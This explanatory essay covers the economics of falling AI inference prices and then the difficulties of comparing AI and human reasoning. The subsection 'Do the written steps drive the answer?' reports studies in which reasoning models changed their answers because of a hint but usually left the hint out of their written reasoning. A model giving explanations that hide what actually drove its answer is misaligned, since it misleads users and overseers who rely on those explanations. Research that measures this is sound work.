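The totals for the year have the same problem, because nobody knows how much use would have grown without the price cuts. Dividing the growth in tokens by the fall in price, both in logs, gives an elasticity of about 2.2. But if token use would have grown fivefold even at constant prices, lower prices would account for only the remaining 8.8-fold growth, and the elasticity would be 1.2. If use would have grown tenfold anyway, the elasticity would be 0.8, and lower prices would have reduced spending.

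Data from Ramp, a company that handles business expenses, show a similar pattern. *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that Ramp customers' token use rose 85-fold and their spending on AI rose 29-fold from January 2025 to mid-November 2026. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, also gives an elasticity of 4.3 for these customers, based on an 11.1-fold rise in tokens and a 43% fall in price. But Tunguz reports that their spending rose 4.7-fold, which would mean the average price fell 58% and the elasticity was 2.8. Neither elasticity accounts for growth that would have happened without the fall in price.

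In October, Phillips reported in *The AI boom has a new complication* (2026) that token spending by Ramp's business customers had been flat for two months while their use kept rising. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, said this had not happened before. Ramp's price index had fallen 48% since late February.

In June, Fortune (2026) reported that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025, but the index it cited, from the data firm Silicon Data, may measure price rather than total spending. The article quoted Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, who called the increase the Jevons paradox in action, with cheaper tokens driving spending up. Phillips describes Silicon Data's index as an average price per million tokens, weighted by volume. If Fortune used that index, its doubling meant that buyers were paying twice as much for an average token, probably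 because they had moved to more expensive models. That would suggest demand for better models, but it wouldn't show what buyers do when tokens get cheaper.

Anthropic's sales are stronger evidence that total spending can grow quickly. Tunguz reports that Anthropic's revenue grew 13.6-fold, to $16.3 billion, in the first half of 2026. Quarterly sales growth had jumped from 48% to 132% when Claude Opus 4.5 reduced the cost per task in November 2025. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through channels that corporate card data don't cover, so Ramp's figures may understate spending. But Opus 4.5 was also more capable, and some of the new revenue may have been taken from competitors.

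### Three weeks of discounts

A sale on OpenRouter that began in July 2026 came closer to an experiment. OpenAI had launched three versions of GPT-5.6, Sol, Terra and Luna, on 9 July. From 27 July to 14 August, Terra and Luna were half price on OpenRouter while Sol stayed at full price. On 30 July OpenAI also cut its list prices by 20% for Terra and 80% for Luna, which brought the total discounts on OpenRouter to 60% and 90%.

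According to OpenRouter's August 2026 post *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, average daily use of Terra rose 5.6-fold during the sale and use of Luna rose 13.8-fold. Use of Sol, which wasn't yet discounted, rose only 1.1-fold, so general enthusiasm for GPT-5.6 doesn't explain the larger increases. Sol's use rose sharply when it got its own 50% discount on 17 August.

The post gives no figures for spending. If the full discounts had applied throughout, the increases in token use would have raised spending to about 2.2 times its earlier level on Terra (5.6 × 0.4) and 1.4 times on Luna (13.8 × 0.1), implying elasticities of 1.9 and 1.1. These are rough estimates, because the full discounts covered only 16 of the 19 days and the mix of input and output tokens may have changed.

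Much of the increase may have come from users switching from other models. Terra and Luna's share of all tokens on OpenRouter rose 7.1 percentage points, from 0.7% to 7.8%, while other companies' models lost 5.3 points and other OpenAI models lost 1.9 (the totals differ slightly because of rounding). OpenRouter therefore attributes about three-quarters of the gain to share taken from other companies.

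These shares don't show how many tokens competitors lost, because a company's share can fall while its use rises. Suppose OpenRouter handled 100 tokens before the sale and 110 during it. Models from companies other than OpenAI would have gone from 92.9 tokens to 96.4, even though their share fell from 92.9% to 87.6%. OpenRouter reports that use of other companies' models rose gently during the sale. If it would have risen faster without the discounts, the sale took business from those companies. If it would have risen just as much, most of Terra and Luna's new use was additional. The published figures don't show which is true.

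Some of the new use lasted after the sale. Of more than 100,000 customers who used Terra or Luna during the sale, about 32% used them again in the following six days. Total use was 1.38 times as high as during the sale, so the customers who stayed must have included some very heavy users. But OpenAI's cuts to its list prices were permanent, so customers who stayed with Luna were still paying 80% less than at launch.

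The sale shows that many developers will quickly try a cheaper model. But doing so is unusually easy for OpenRouter's customers, and the post doesn't report what they built with it.

### Why token counts rise

Token counts can rise because people find new uses for models, do more of what they already did, use more tokens on each task, or switch from another supplier. New uses are the most relevant to whether cheap inference creates new products.

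Tokens per task have risen a lot. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) studied 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic and describe a shift from models that answer in one pass to models that reason in several steps. They found that the average prompt had grown from roughly 1,500 tokens in early 2024 to more than 6,000. Token use for the same task can also vary widely with a model's effort setting. Dubach reports that Claude Opus 5.5 used 218 million output tokens on the Artificial Analysis tests at maximum effort and about a tenth as many at low effort.

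Agents can raise token counts and lower the average price per token even if no supplier changes its prices. An agent usually resends the whole record of its work to the model with each call. Providers keep, or cache, text that the model has recently processed and may charge up to 90% less for it. Suppose a task involves a 10,000-token document and input costs $1 per million tokens. Sending the document once costs one cent. An agent that sends it 40 times uses 400,000 tokens, of which 390,000 are cached and cost $0.10 per million, for a total of 4.9 cents.

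Token use has risen 40-fold and spending 4.9-fold, so the average price per token has fallen 88%. The customer wasn't responding to a lower price, although an analyst with only these totals might calculate a price elasticity of about 1.8. Chris Clark, OpenRouter's chief operating officer, told Phillips that caching by agents was one reason average prices had fallen in 2026.

Growth on a single platform can also overstate growth in the whole market, because some of it comes from customers switching suppliers. Dubach estimates that OpenRouter's volume grew about 27-fold a year over 20 months. Tokens sold directly through Google's programming interface grew 4.6-fold in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and tokens across all of Google's products grew 6.7-fold between its 2025 and 2026 developer conferences. Google is only one company, but the gap suggests that much of OpenRouter's growth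 came from customers who would otherwise have bought tokens elsewhere. The total across Google's products is an imperfect comparison, because it includes products in which Google decides when to run a model and users pay nothing per token.

Even within OpenRouter, customers often change models. Zhang and colleagues found that a new frontier model loses half its share of revenue within 12 weeks of its initial growth, and that newer models from other companies take about four-fifths of the lost share. Most of this switching happens when developers replace the model in an existing application.

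Launches of new models can show whether demand grows or users only switch models. Demirer and colleagues tracked use of the most popular models for 20 days before and after several launches. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose. That same month, Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and cheap but not a frontier model. This time, use of other models fell little, and total use grew along with use of the new model. The launches of Gemini 2.5 Flash and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, which were also fast and cheap, didn't cause visible switching either.

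This is some of the best evidence that cheap, fast models can expand the market instead of just dividing it differently, but it comes from a handful of launches with no control group. A large new customer may have joined OpenRouter at the same time, or existing Google customers may have moved their traffic there. Among the major launches, only Grok Code Fast 1 coincided with an unusual jump in total tokens.

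### Do cheaper tokens mean bigger budgets?

Cheap tokens can change how developers design software. A developer who pays ten cents per call might have a writing program check a document once, when the user asks. At a hundredth of a cent per call, the program could check every paragraph whenever it changes, compare the document with earlier versions, and look up each factual claim. Dubach suggests that agents making hundreds of calls per task could cause demand to grow faster than prices fall.

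Cheaper inference raises total spending only if the number of calls grows by a larger factor than the price falls. In the writing program, the price per call has fallen 1,000-fold, so spending rises only if the program makes more than 1,000 calls per document or becomes useful enough to attract many more users. If the new design makes 200 calls per document, the cost per document falls from ten cents to two, and users spend less on inference even though the product may have changed completely.

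Dubach also gives a reason to expect spending to stay the same. Suppose a bank has approved $2 million for reviewing contracts with AI, and its supplier cuts its prices to a tenth. The bank can now review ten times as many contracts for the same money, but the lower price gives the manager little reason to ask for a bigger budget. Spending stays at $2 million, so the elasticity is 1. If the bank has only three times as many contracts to review, it will spend less than before.

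Fixed budgets could explain why use rose but spending didn't among Ramp's customers in August and September, and on OpenRouter in the four weeks to mid-November. But Phillips's sources attribute falling average prices partly to businesses moving work to cheaper models, and that shift could also hold spending down. Budgets also change from year to year. A bank that finds the reviews valuable may approve $5 million next time, and a new company with no existing budget will spend more as it gains customers. The fixed-budget argument works best for established buyers in the months after a price cut, while the software design argument is about products that may take a year or more to build.

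### Counting new products

Counts of new apps and software projects measure new products more directly than token counts do. In *Where's the Shovelware?*, published in September 2025, the software developer Mike Judge asked why AI coding tools hadn't produced a flood of new software if they made programmers as productive as people claimed. He collected counts of new mobile apps, computer games, website names and public projects on GitHub, where programmers share code, and found no jump after the tools became popular.

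That finding is now dated. In early 2026 the app-tracking firm Appfigures reported a sharp rise in new releases on Apple's App Store. GitHub's *Octoverse* report for 2025 also shows rapid growth in software that calls a language model. In the year to August 2025, developers created nearly 700,000 public projects containing standard code for doing this, 178% more than in the year before.

These counts measure different effects. AI coding tools make it cheaper to write any program, including a game or a calculator that doesn't use AI when it runs. They lower the fixed cost, F, in the entry condition for a new product, while cheap inference inside a finished product lowers the cost of each use, c. Better coding tools alone could explain a rise in new apps. GitHub's count of projects that call a model is more direct evidence that cheap inference leads to new products, but many of those projects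 are experiments or copies that nobody uses, and models were improving as well as getting cheaper while the count grew.

Counts of new companies are even harder to interpret. Americans filed about 3.5 million applications to start businesses in 2019 and 5.4 million in 2021, according to the US Census Bureau. That rise came before ChatGPT was released, so a high number in 2025 or 2026 wouldn't by itself be evidence that AI had an effect. Many applications also never lead to a business with employees.

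A better test would compare products that depend on cheap inference to different degrees. If lower prices are the cause, new products should appear mainly for tasks, such as captioning old photographs, where each use needs many model calls and brings in little money. They should also appear soon after price cuts on existing models, when capability hasn't changed. The GPT-5.6 sale was a chance to check this, because OpenRouter can identify many of the applications that use it. A count of applications that started during the sale and still had users months later would be much more informative than the rise in tokens.

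In *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation* (2024), the economists Tania Babina, Anastassia Fedyk, Alex He and James Hodson used job histories and job advertisements to measure how many workers with AI skills US companies hired between 2010 and 2018. Companies that invested more in AI grew faster in sales and employment, and also registered more trademarks and obtained more product patents. They found little sign that these companies grew by cutting costs.

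Growing companies may simply have more money for AI specialists, so Babina and colleagues also compared companies by where they had traditionally recruited, which was less likely to depend on their prospects. Companies that had recruited from universities already strong in AI research could hire specialists more easily when commercial interest in AI rose. The results held up in this comparison, and they support the idea that AI can lead to new products. But the gains were concentrated in large companies, and the AI required expensive specialists. The study ended before language models became cheap to use, so it can't show whether low prices extend the same benefits to small firms without specialists.

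### What consumers gain

Many people use AI without paying for it, so sales figures miss part of its value. Consumer surplus is the difference between what something is worth to people and what they pay for it. In August 2025, Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated in the *Wall Street Journal* that generative AI had given Americans $97 billion of consumer surplus in 2024.

Researchers offered people a choice between keeping access to generative AI for a month and giving it up for money. They varied the amount to estimate how much compensation people would need, which averaged about $98 a month. Roughly 82 million American adults used the tools, so the total comes to about $97 billion a year. The companies' US revenue from these products was only about $7 billion.

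The estimate suggests that people value AI much more than their spending implies. The figure depends on the method, because people often ask for more money to give something up than they would pay to get it. It also measures the value of having AI at all, so a user who would demand $98 to give up a chatbot might place hardly any value on a tenfold fall in its running cost. Cheap inference helps explain why companies can offer free chatbots to millions of people, but the study doesn't estimate how many would lose access at 2023 prices.

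The figure also covers existing tools as a group and does not separate new activities from easier ways of doing old ones. Someone who uses a chatbot to write the same emails faster gains consumer surplus, and so does someone who uses one to identify a box of electronic parts that would otherwise have stayed in the cupboard.

### Productivity and the tasks nobody did before

If cheap inference were transforming the economy, the effect should eventually appear in productivity. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu predicted that AI would raise US total factor productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Total factor productivity measures how much the economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Acemoglu's forecast uses a simple approximation:

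gain in productivity = share of the economy in tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu started from an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of the work in the economy, and assumed that using it would be profitable for 23% of that work within ten years, or 4.6% of all work. Experiments with AI tools suggested labour savings of about 27%, which is about 14.4% of total costs once capital is included. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66%. Acemoglu then lowered the forecast to 0.53% because the experiments had used tasks that are easy to learn, and AI may help less with work where success is hard to define.

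The 23% comes from the study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues. General language models are cheaper to set up than the custom systems in that study. If the share were 49%, as in its low-cost scenario, Acemoglu's formula would give a gain of 1.4% over ten years. Even if AI were profitable for all the affected work, the gain would be 2.9%. Lower prices alone can't produce a large effect in this calculation. AI would also have to affect more kinds of work or save more on each task.

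Acemoglu's calculation mostly leaves out new products. A task that nobody does has no share of the economy, so making it affordable adds nothing to the result. Acemoglu recognises that new tasks can raise productivity but doesn't add them to the main forecast, arguing that the industry has concentrated on automating existing work. Acemoglu also warns that some new tasks, such as producing deepfakes or manipulative advertising, could make people worse off while raising GDP, by 2% in one illustration.

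Autor and colleagues found that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had jobs with titles that didn't exist in 1940, which is some reason to take new tasks seriously. But that change took nearly 80 years, so new tasks could still contribute little in the ten years that Acemoglu's forecast covers.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* (2024), but chose different estimates for the share of work affected and the savings on it. Their median forecast was that AI would add 0.68 percentage points to productivity growth every year, with a range from 0.07 to 1.24. Acemoglu's 0.66% is the total for a decade, or less than 0.07 points a year, which is about a tenth of that median. The economists disagree mainly about existing work, and new products would add to either forecast.

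Recent productivity figures don't settle the matter. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. This is about the average since 1947, but above the 1.5% annual average between 2007 and 2019. Adding Aghion and Bunel's median estimate to that 1.5% gives almost exactly 2.2%, and adding Acemoglu's estimate gives less than 1.6%.

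The match with Aghion and Bunel's forecast could easily be a coincidence. Productivity growth often changes by more than a percentage point from year to year, for reasons such as recessions and changes in hiring. Output per hour also rises when companies give workers more equipment, while both forecasts are for total factor productivity, which excludes that effect. Heavy investment in data centres could therefore raise the official figure before AI makes workers elsewhere more productive.

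Measured productivity may also understate the early benefits of AI. Brynjolfsson and fellow economists Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that companies adopting a major technology must first redesign their work and train people. Statisticians count the hours spent on this but miss much of what it creates, so measured productivity is too low at first and too high once the investment pays off. If they are right, ordinary productivity growth in 2026 doesn't rule out large gains later, but it isn't evidence for them either.

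## What can a comparison of AI and human reasoning show?

Anyone who argues that cheap inference matters more than human-like reasoning assumes that we can tell how closely AI reasoning resembles a person's. People who compare the two may want to know whether a model's answers are as good as a person's, whether it reaches them in a similar way, or whether it will keep succeeding on problems unlike those in the test. Good evidence on one of these questions can be weak evidence on the others.

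A pocket calculator adds as accurately as any accountant, though it works nothing like one. It is just as reliable with numbers nobody has added before. A student who memorises last year's exam answers may match the best in the class until the questions change. A child who adds on her fingers reasons like a person but often gets the sum wrong.

Most studies compare answers, because that takes only a test and a marking scheme. Comparing mistakes can reveal something about the process too. Suppose a model and a clerk each sort 90% of letters correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be right on 81% of the letters and both wrong on 1%, so their results would match on 82%. The overlap beyond chance is:

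(observed match − expected match) ÷ (1 − expected match)

If their results match on 91% of the letters, the overlap is 0.5 on a scale where 1 means identical mistakes. Nakamura and colleagues found this kind of overlap between models and students, who struggled with the same political texts. But an ambiguous text can confuse anyone, so shared mistakes suggest a similar process without proving it.

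### Ability and performance

People who know how to do something can still fail a test of it. Psychologists therefore distinguish performance, what someone does on a particular occasion, from competence, the underlying knowledge or ability. Firestone, in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), argues that researchers who compare people with machines have neglected this distinction.

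When psychologists show babies an object floating in mid-air, they stare at it for longer than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expect things to fall. They may drop their toys only because they can't control their hands well, not because they don't understand gravity. Chimpanzees don't learn to speak English, possibly because their vocal tracts are the wrong shape, so one team taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar, which confirmed that chimpanzees and people differ in their ability to learn language, even when speech isn't required.

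Firestone applies the same reasoning to image recognition. Some programs had to choose from a fixed list of labels, with no way to answer "a pattern of bars", and they confidently labelled a meaningless pattern of bars and swirls "crossword puzzle". When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from the same labels, people chose the programs' seemingly bizarre answers more often than chance would predict. Researchers can make comparisons fairer by putting human limits on machines, putting machine limits on people, or adapting the task to each.

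Some differences remain after these adjustments. Nine image-recognition networks did little better than guessing when judging whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial. Neither eyesight nor the choice of labels could explain the difference.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, extend the argument to language models. They think researchers are quick to doubt that a model's success shows real ability, but rarely ask whether a failure hides an ability the model has. They call one resulting error "auxiliary oversight", which means assuming that a model lacks an ability whenever it fails a test, even though something else may have caused the failure.

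In one study, people beat language models at matching verbs to subjects across nested clauses. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models got only the sentences. When another researcher, Andrew Lampinen, put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

A critic could object that this makes every failure excusable, but the defence holds only if it passes a follow-up test. In another dispute, models that could solve letter puzzles such as "ABC is to ABE as MNO is to what?" did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which models did badly without a programming tool. Their explanation can be tested by giving a model such a tool, and it is wrong if the model still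 fails the shuffled puzzles.

The other error, "mechanistic chauvinism", is to assume that a model has no real ability because its method isn't human. In Millière and Rathkopf's example, a model with a general method for addition can add, even if no person would use that method. A model that has only memorised a table of sums can't, because it fails on any sum outside the table.

A real example comes from clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add on a 113-hour clock, using only some of the possible sums. When they examined its calculations, they found that it used sines and cosines, in effect adding angles around a circle. This is a strange way to add, but it also worked on the sums left out of training.

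### "The Illusion of Thinking"

Many readers took *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, June 2025) as proof that reasoning models don't really reason. The researchers gave models four puzzles that become harder as they get bigger, while the rules stay the same. A simulator checked every move.

In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. The other puzzles involve swapping two rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

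On the easiest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. Beyond a certain size, both kinds failed almost every time. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to fall sharply at seven or eight disks. As they approached that point, they also wrote fewer reasoning tokens, although they were well below their token limit. Giving them the correct procedure in the prompt barely helped.

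Their failures were also uneven. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but made a mistake before move 50 with 12. It almost always solved the 31-move puzzle with five disks, yet failed an 11-move River Crossing puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles may be rare on the web, and therefore in the models' training data.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, objected that long solutions don't fit in the space available. At about ten tokens per move, the final list alone would need:

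| Disks | Fewest moves | Tokens for the list of moves |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

The models could write at most 64,000 tokens, too few for a full answer to puzzles with 13 or more disks. But that limit doesn't explain a collapse at eight disks. Lawsen argued that models choose to stop early, and he cited an output in which a model wrote that it was stopping to keep its answer short.

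The revised version of *The Illusion of Thinking* drops puzzles with more than 12 disks, but shows that models usually made an illegal move long before they could have run out of space for their output. With eight disks, the first error came at around move 40 of 255, so stopping early can't explain it.

Lawsen was right about a more embarrassing problem, which is that the original study marked models as failing puzzles that have no solution. These were the puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. The revised version keeps only puzzles with fewer than six pairs and reports that the models it tested mostly failed from three pairs upwards.

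In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated both tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro, running each puzzle ten times. When given only solvable River Crossing puzzles, Gemini reliably handled 100 pairs with a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. In the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for a few moves at a time to keep each answer short, but Gemini still began failing at around eight disks. The River Crossing collapse was therefore partly due to a flaw in the test and partly due to the limits of particular models, while the Tower of Hanoi failures were real.

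Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues reply that this tests something else, just as a maths teacher who asks students to solve an integral by hand isn't interested in what software can do. Both sides have a point. Having the model write a program is the better approach for a customer who needs the list of moves, but researchers have to forbid it if they want to know whether a model can carry out a long procedure unaided.

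Plenty of people who fully understand the Tower of Hanoi would also make a mistake writing out 255 moves. The Apple study didn't test people on its puzzles, so it can't show that the models were worse than people at them.

### Why long tasks go wrong

A sudden drop in accuracy might mean that a model has run out of reasoning ability, or that small errors have built up. If each step had the same independent chance of error, accuracy would fall gradually as tasks got longer. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) found that models don't behave this way. They propose that a model's internal calculations are slightly off in a consistent direction, so the error grows with the length of the task and causes a wrong answer only when it crosses a threshold.

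Their formula has two numbers to fit for each model and prompt: a noise rate, r, and the number of plausible kinds of wrong answer, q. When q is 2, it simplifies to:

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1 ÷ (r × length²))

With an invented noise rate of 0.0001, and an independent error rate chosen to give the same accuracy at length 100, the two theories predict:

| Length of task | Accuracy if errors are independent | Accuracy if errors build up |
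|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96% | almost 100% |
| 50 | 80% | 98% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 40% | 22% |
| 400 | 16% | 6% |

When small errors build up, results stay near-perfect and then fall steeply, which is easy to mistake for a collapse of reasoning. Raju and Netrapalli tested the full formula on eight tasks, including arithmetic and list reversal, with three models and about 200,000 prompts. It fitted well in most cases but failed completely in one. Netrapalli works for Google DeepMind, which makes two of the three models.

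Even if this explanation is right, the models are still unreliable on long procedures, but it suggests different remedies, such as shorter steps or a program. *LEAD* (2026) uses a test that can further separate the possible causes. The model receives the best strategy and must write out each move and the resulting position, so researchers can tell whether it chose a bad move or lost track of the disks.

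Newer models get further before failing. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) used nine kinds of puzzle of increasing difficulty. GPT-5 Pro managed most of them up to level five or six, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models in Apple's study, typically failed between levels one and three on the harder puzzles. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* that models from GPT-5.5 onwards no longer have the problem Apple found, which he attributed to a quirk of training.

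A related problem does affect a later model. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, asked models to work out a hidden logical formula one term at a time. They supplied all the earlier terms, so a model couldn't carry forward its own wrong answers. To find the next term, it had to cancel out the effects of the earlier ones, which takes more work as the formula grows. GPT-5.6 Sol got the next term right in 10 of 10 attempts after 15 terms, but in only 3 of 100 after 127. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 6 of 10 to 3 of 100. Letting models write and run code largely prevented the decline.

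Bubeck may still be right about the Tower of Hanoi, since this task is different. But this task shows that a model can handle every kind of step in a problem and still fail when the problem takes enough steps.

### Do the written steps drive the answer?

Researchers have tested whether the intermediate steps that reasoning models write are a direct record of how they reached an answer. They give a model a reason to change its answer, then check whether that reason appears in the steps.

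In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor had suggested a particular option. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the change. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

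Other researchers have changed the steps to test whether the answer changes. Quanta Magazine describes a 2025 study by Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, which found that 30% to 60% of the steps written by leading open models had minimal effect on their answers to mathematics questions. Removing half the steps barely reduced accuracy. In a 2024 study at New York University, rows of dots could replace readable reasoning. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University found that replacing correct reasoning with incorrect or irrelevant text didn't make a model worse at a formal reasoning task. Kambhampati compares the steps to mumbling to jog one's memory, where the words matter less than what they bring to mind.

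Leaving out the hint conceals a cause of the answer, which is a serious problem for anyone relying on the explanation, but a step that makes no difference may just be redundant. Someone who adds up a column of numbers a second time has really checked the total, even if it stays the same. And if 30% to 60% of the steps had little effect on the answer, the other 40% to 70% had some.

A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything about it. But METR found in 2025 that when a hint was too complicated for a model to use without working through it in writing, the written steps nearly always revealed that the model had used it. Written reasoning may therefore be most informative on hard problems, where a model needs it.

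Customers often can't see a model's original reasoning steps, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic keep them private. When OpenAI published the reasoning behind its 2026 disproof of a famous conjecture, it released a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of another model.

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported that people's explanations can be unreliable too. They asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but explained their choice by the quality of the stockings. Nearly all denied that the position could have affected them.

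This makes it risky to compare how people and AI models reason by comparing their explanations. In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, Walter Quattrociocchi (2026) describes an experiment in which 50 people and six language models rated the credibility of news sources. The ratings were often similar, but people justified theirs with facts, past events and experience, while the models' justifications relied on patterns of language. Quattrociocchi concludes that models "correlate" where people judge. The experiment shows that the stated reasons differ, but it can't show how either group reached its ratings, because neither people nor models reliably report that.

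### People also rely on patterns

People reason less logically than critics often suggest when contrasting them with AI. For example, someone might argue that no addictive things are inexpensive and some cigarettes are inexpensive, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, since the premises could still be true if cigarettes were the only addictive things. In a 1983 study by Jonathan Evans and colleagues, people accepted 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions like this one, but only 10% of those with unbelievable conclusions. They accepted 89% of valid arguments when the conclusion was believable and 56% when it wasn't. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) found that language models make similar mistakes on such problems.

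*The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* (Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) gives simpler examples. Nearly all adults can define an even number, yet they often mistake 798 for an odd one, presumably because two of its digits are odd. People who agree that every three-sided polygon is a triangle still leave out lopsided ones when picking triangles from a set of pictures, and some insist that those aren't really triangles.

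Their main evidence is about how much models can do with patterns. They took texts too recent to be in a model's training data and replaced most of the meaningful words with invented ones. A sentence from a sports report became "in which he dwoiseed 88 plonges for 884 spelchs". Gemini 2.5 Pro translated this as 88 receptions for 884 yards, almost exactly right. The numbers and grammar were enough to suggest American football.

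In another text, a shopper asked whether a Dutch breakfast bacon was safe to eat raw. OpenAI's o3 first turned this into a question about the flavouring MSG. When the researchers restored one word, "Netherlands", the model produced a nearly complete version of the story, but with smoked beef instead of bacon.

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas conclude that pattern matching is a key ingredient of intelligence, not an alternative to it. The examples count against the idea that models only repeat stored text, since nobody had written these passages before. However, the paper presents a few illustrations and leaves the full results for later. It also doesn't show that people and models match patterns in the same way. People are much worse at this task and learn from far less text.

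The model also made mistakes by filling gaps with details typical of the kind of text it was translating. In the sports report, it named the wrong teams and replaced a remark about an underpaid player with one about a player on waivers. Anyone using a model to restore damaged records should expect similar errors, which would be hard to notice because they sound right.

People don't always transfer their skills to new settings either. Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2025) found that children who worked in Indian markets could do complicated sums with prices in their heads but struggled with similar sums in school form. Children at school had the opposite difficulty. A model that fails when a familiar problem is reworded has a real weakness, but one that people share.

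### Which people, under what conditions?

A human baseline is the score people get on the test that a model takes, and it depends heavily on who those people are. On GPQA, the science exam used to track inference prices, experts in each question's field got 65% right. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, although they spent more than half an hour on each question on average and could search the web. Guessing would give 25%. A model that scores 50% therefore does well below the experts and well above the skilled non-experts.

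Collins (2024), in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, gives an example of a weak baseline. A 2023 study compared ChatGPT with doctors on 195 medical questions from Reddit. Raters judged 78% of ChatGPT's answers to be good or very good, but only 22% of the doctors' answers. The doctors were answering strangers on a public forum, probably in spare moments, so the result is weak evidence of how they would answer their own patients.

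Whether AI or people do better can depend on how much time they have. In 2024, METR gave AI agents and human experts the same machine-learning research problems. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. Those agents are now old, but testing any generation of models at a single time limit would give a misleading answer.

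Tools and motivation also affect whether a comparison is fair. A model with a code interpreter should be compared with a person who has a computer, unless the aim is to measure unaided ability. People paid a few cents per answer have little reason to read questions carefully, so the crowd workers in Gilardi and colleagues' study may have been a weak baseline. A fair test also needs the same questions for both, practice for people if the model gets examples, and enough people to estimate how much their results vary.

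Reviews suggest that many published baselines don't meet these standards. Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023) examined claims that AI had surpassed people on popular tests of language understanding. They found that people and systems had often answered different sets of questions, that some of the official answers were wrong, and that researchers gave little information about the people they tested. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines and also found frequent problems with how researchers chose, tested and described their participants. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to design these comparisons before most of today's models existed.

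A comparison can also use an inflated idea of human ability as its baseline, a practice the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls "anthropofabulation" in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*. For example, a critic who faults a model for being swayed by the wording of an argument may be comparing it with an ideal reasoner, since the people in Evans's study were swayed too.

### One score, many abilities

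In 2026, AI produced some results that no person had achieved. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs in a set of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the largest possible number grows only slightly faster than the number of points. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

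By July the AI model Fable had also helped to refute the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns functions that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. According to the conjecture, if such a function passes a certain test based on its rates of change, another function of the same kind can always undo it. Fable found a counterexample, showing that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

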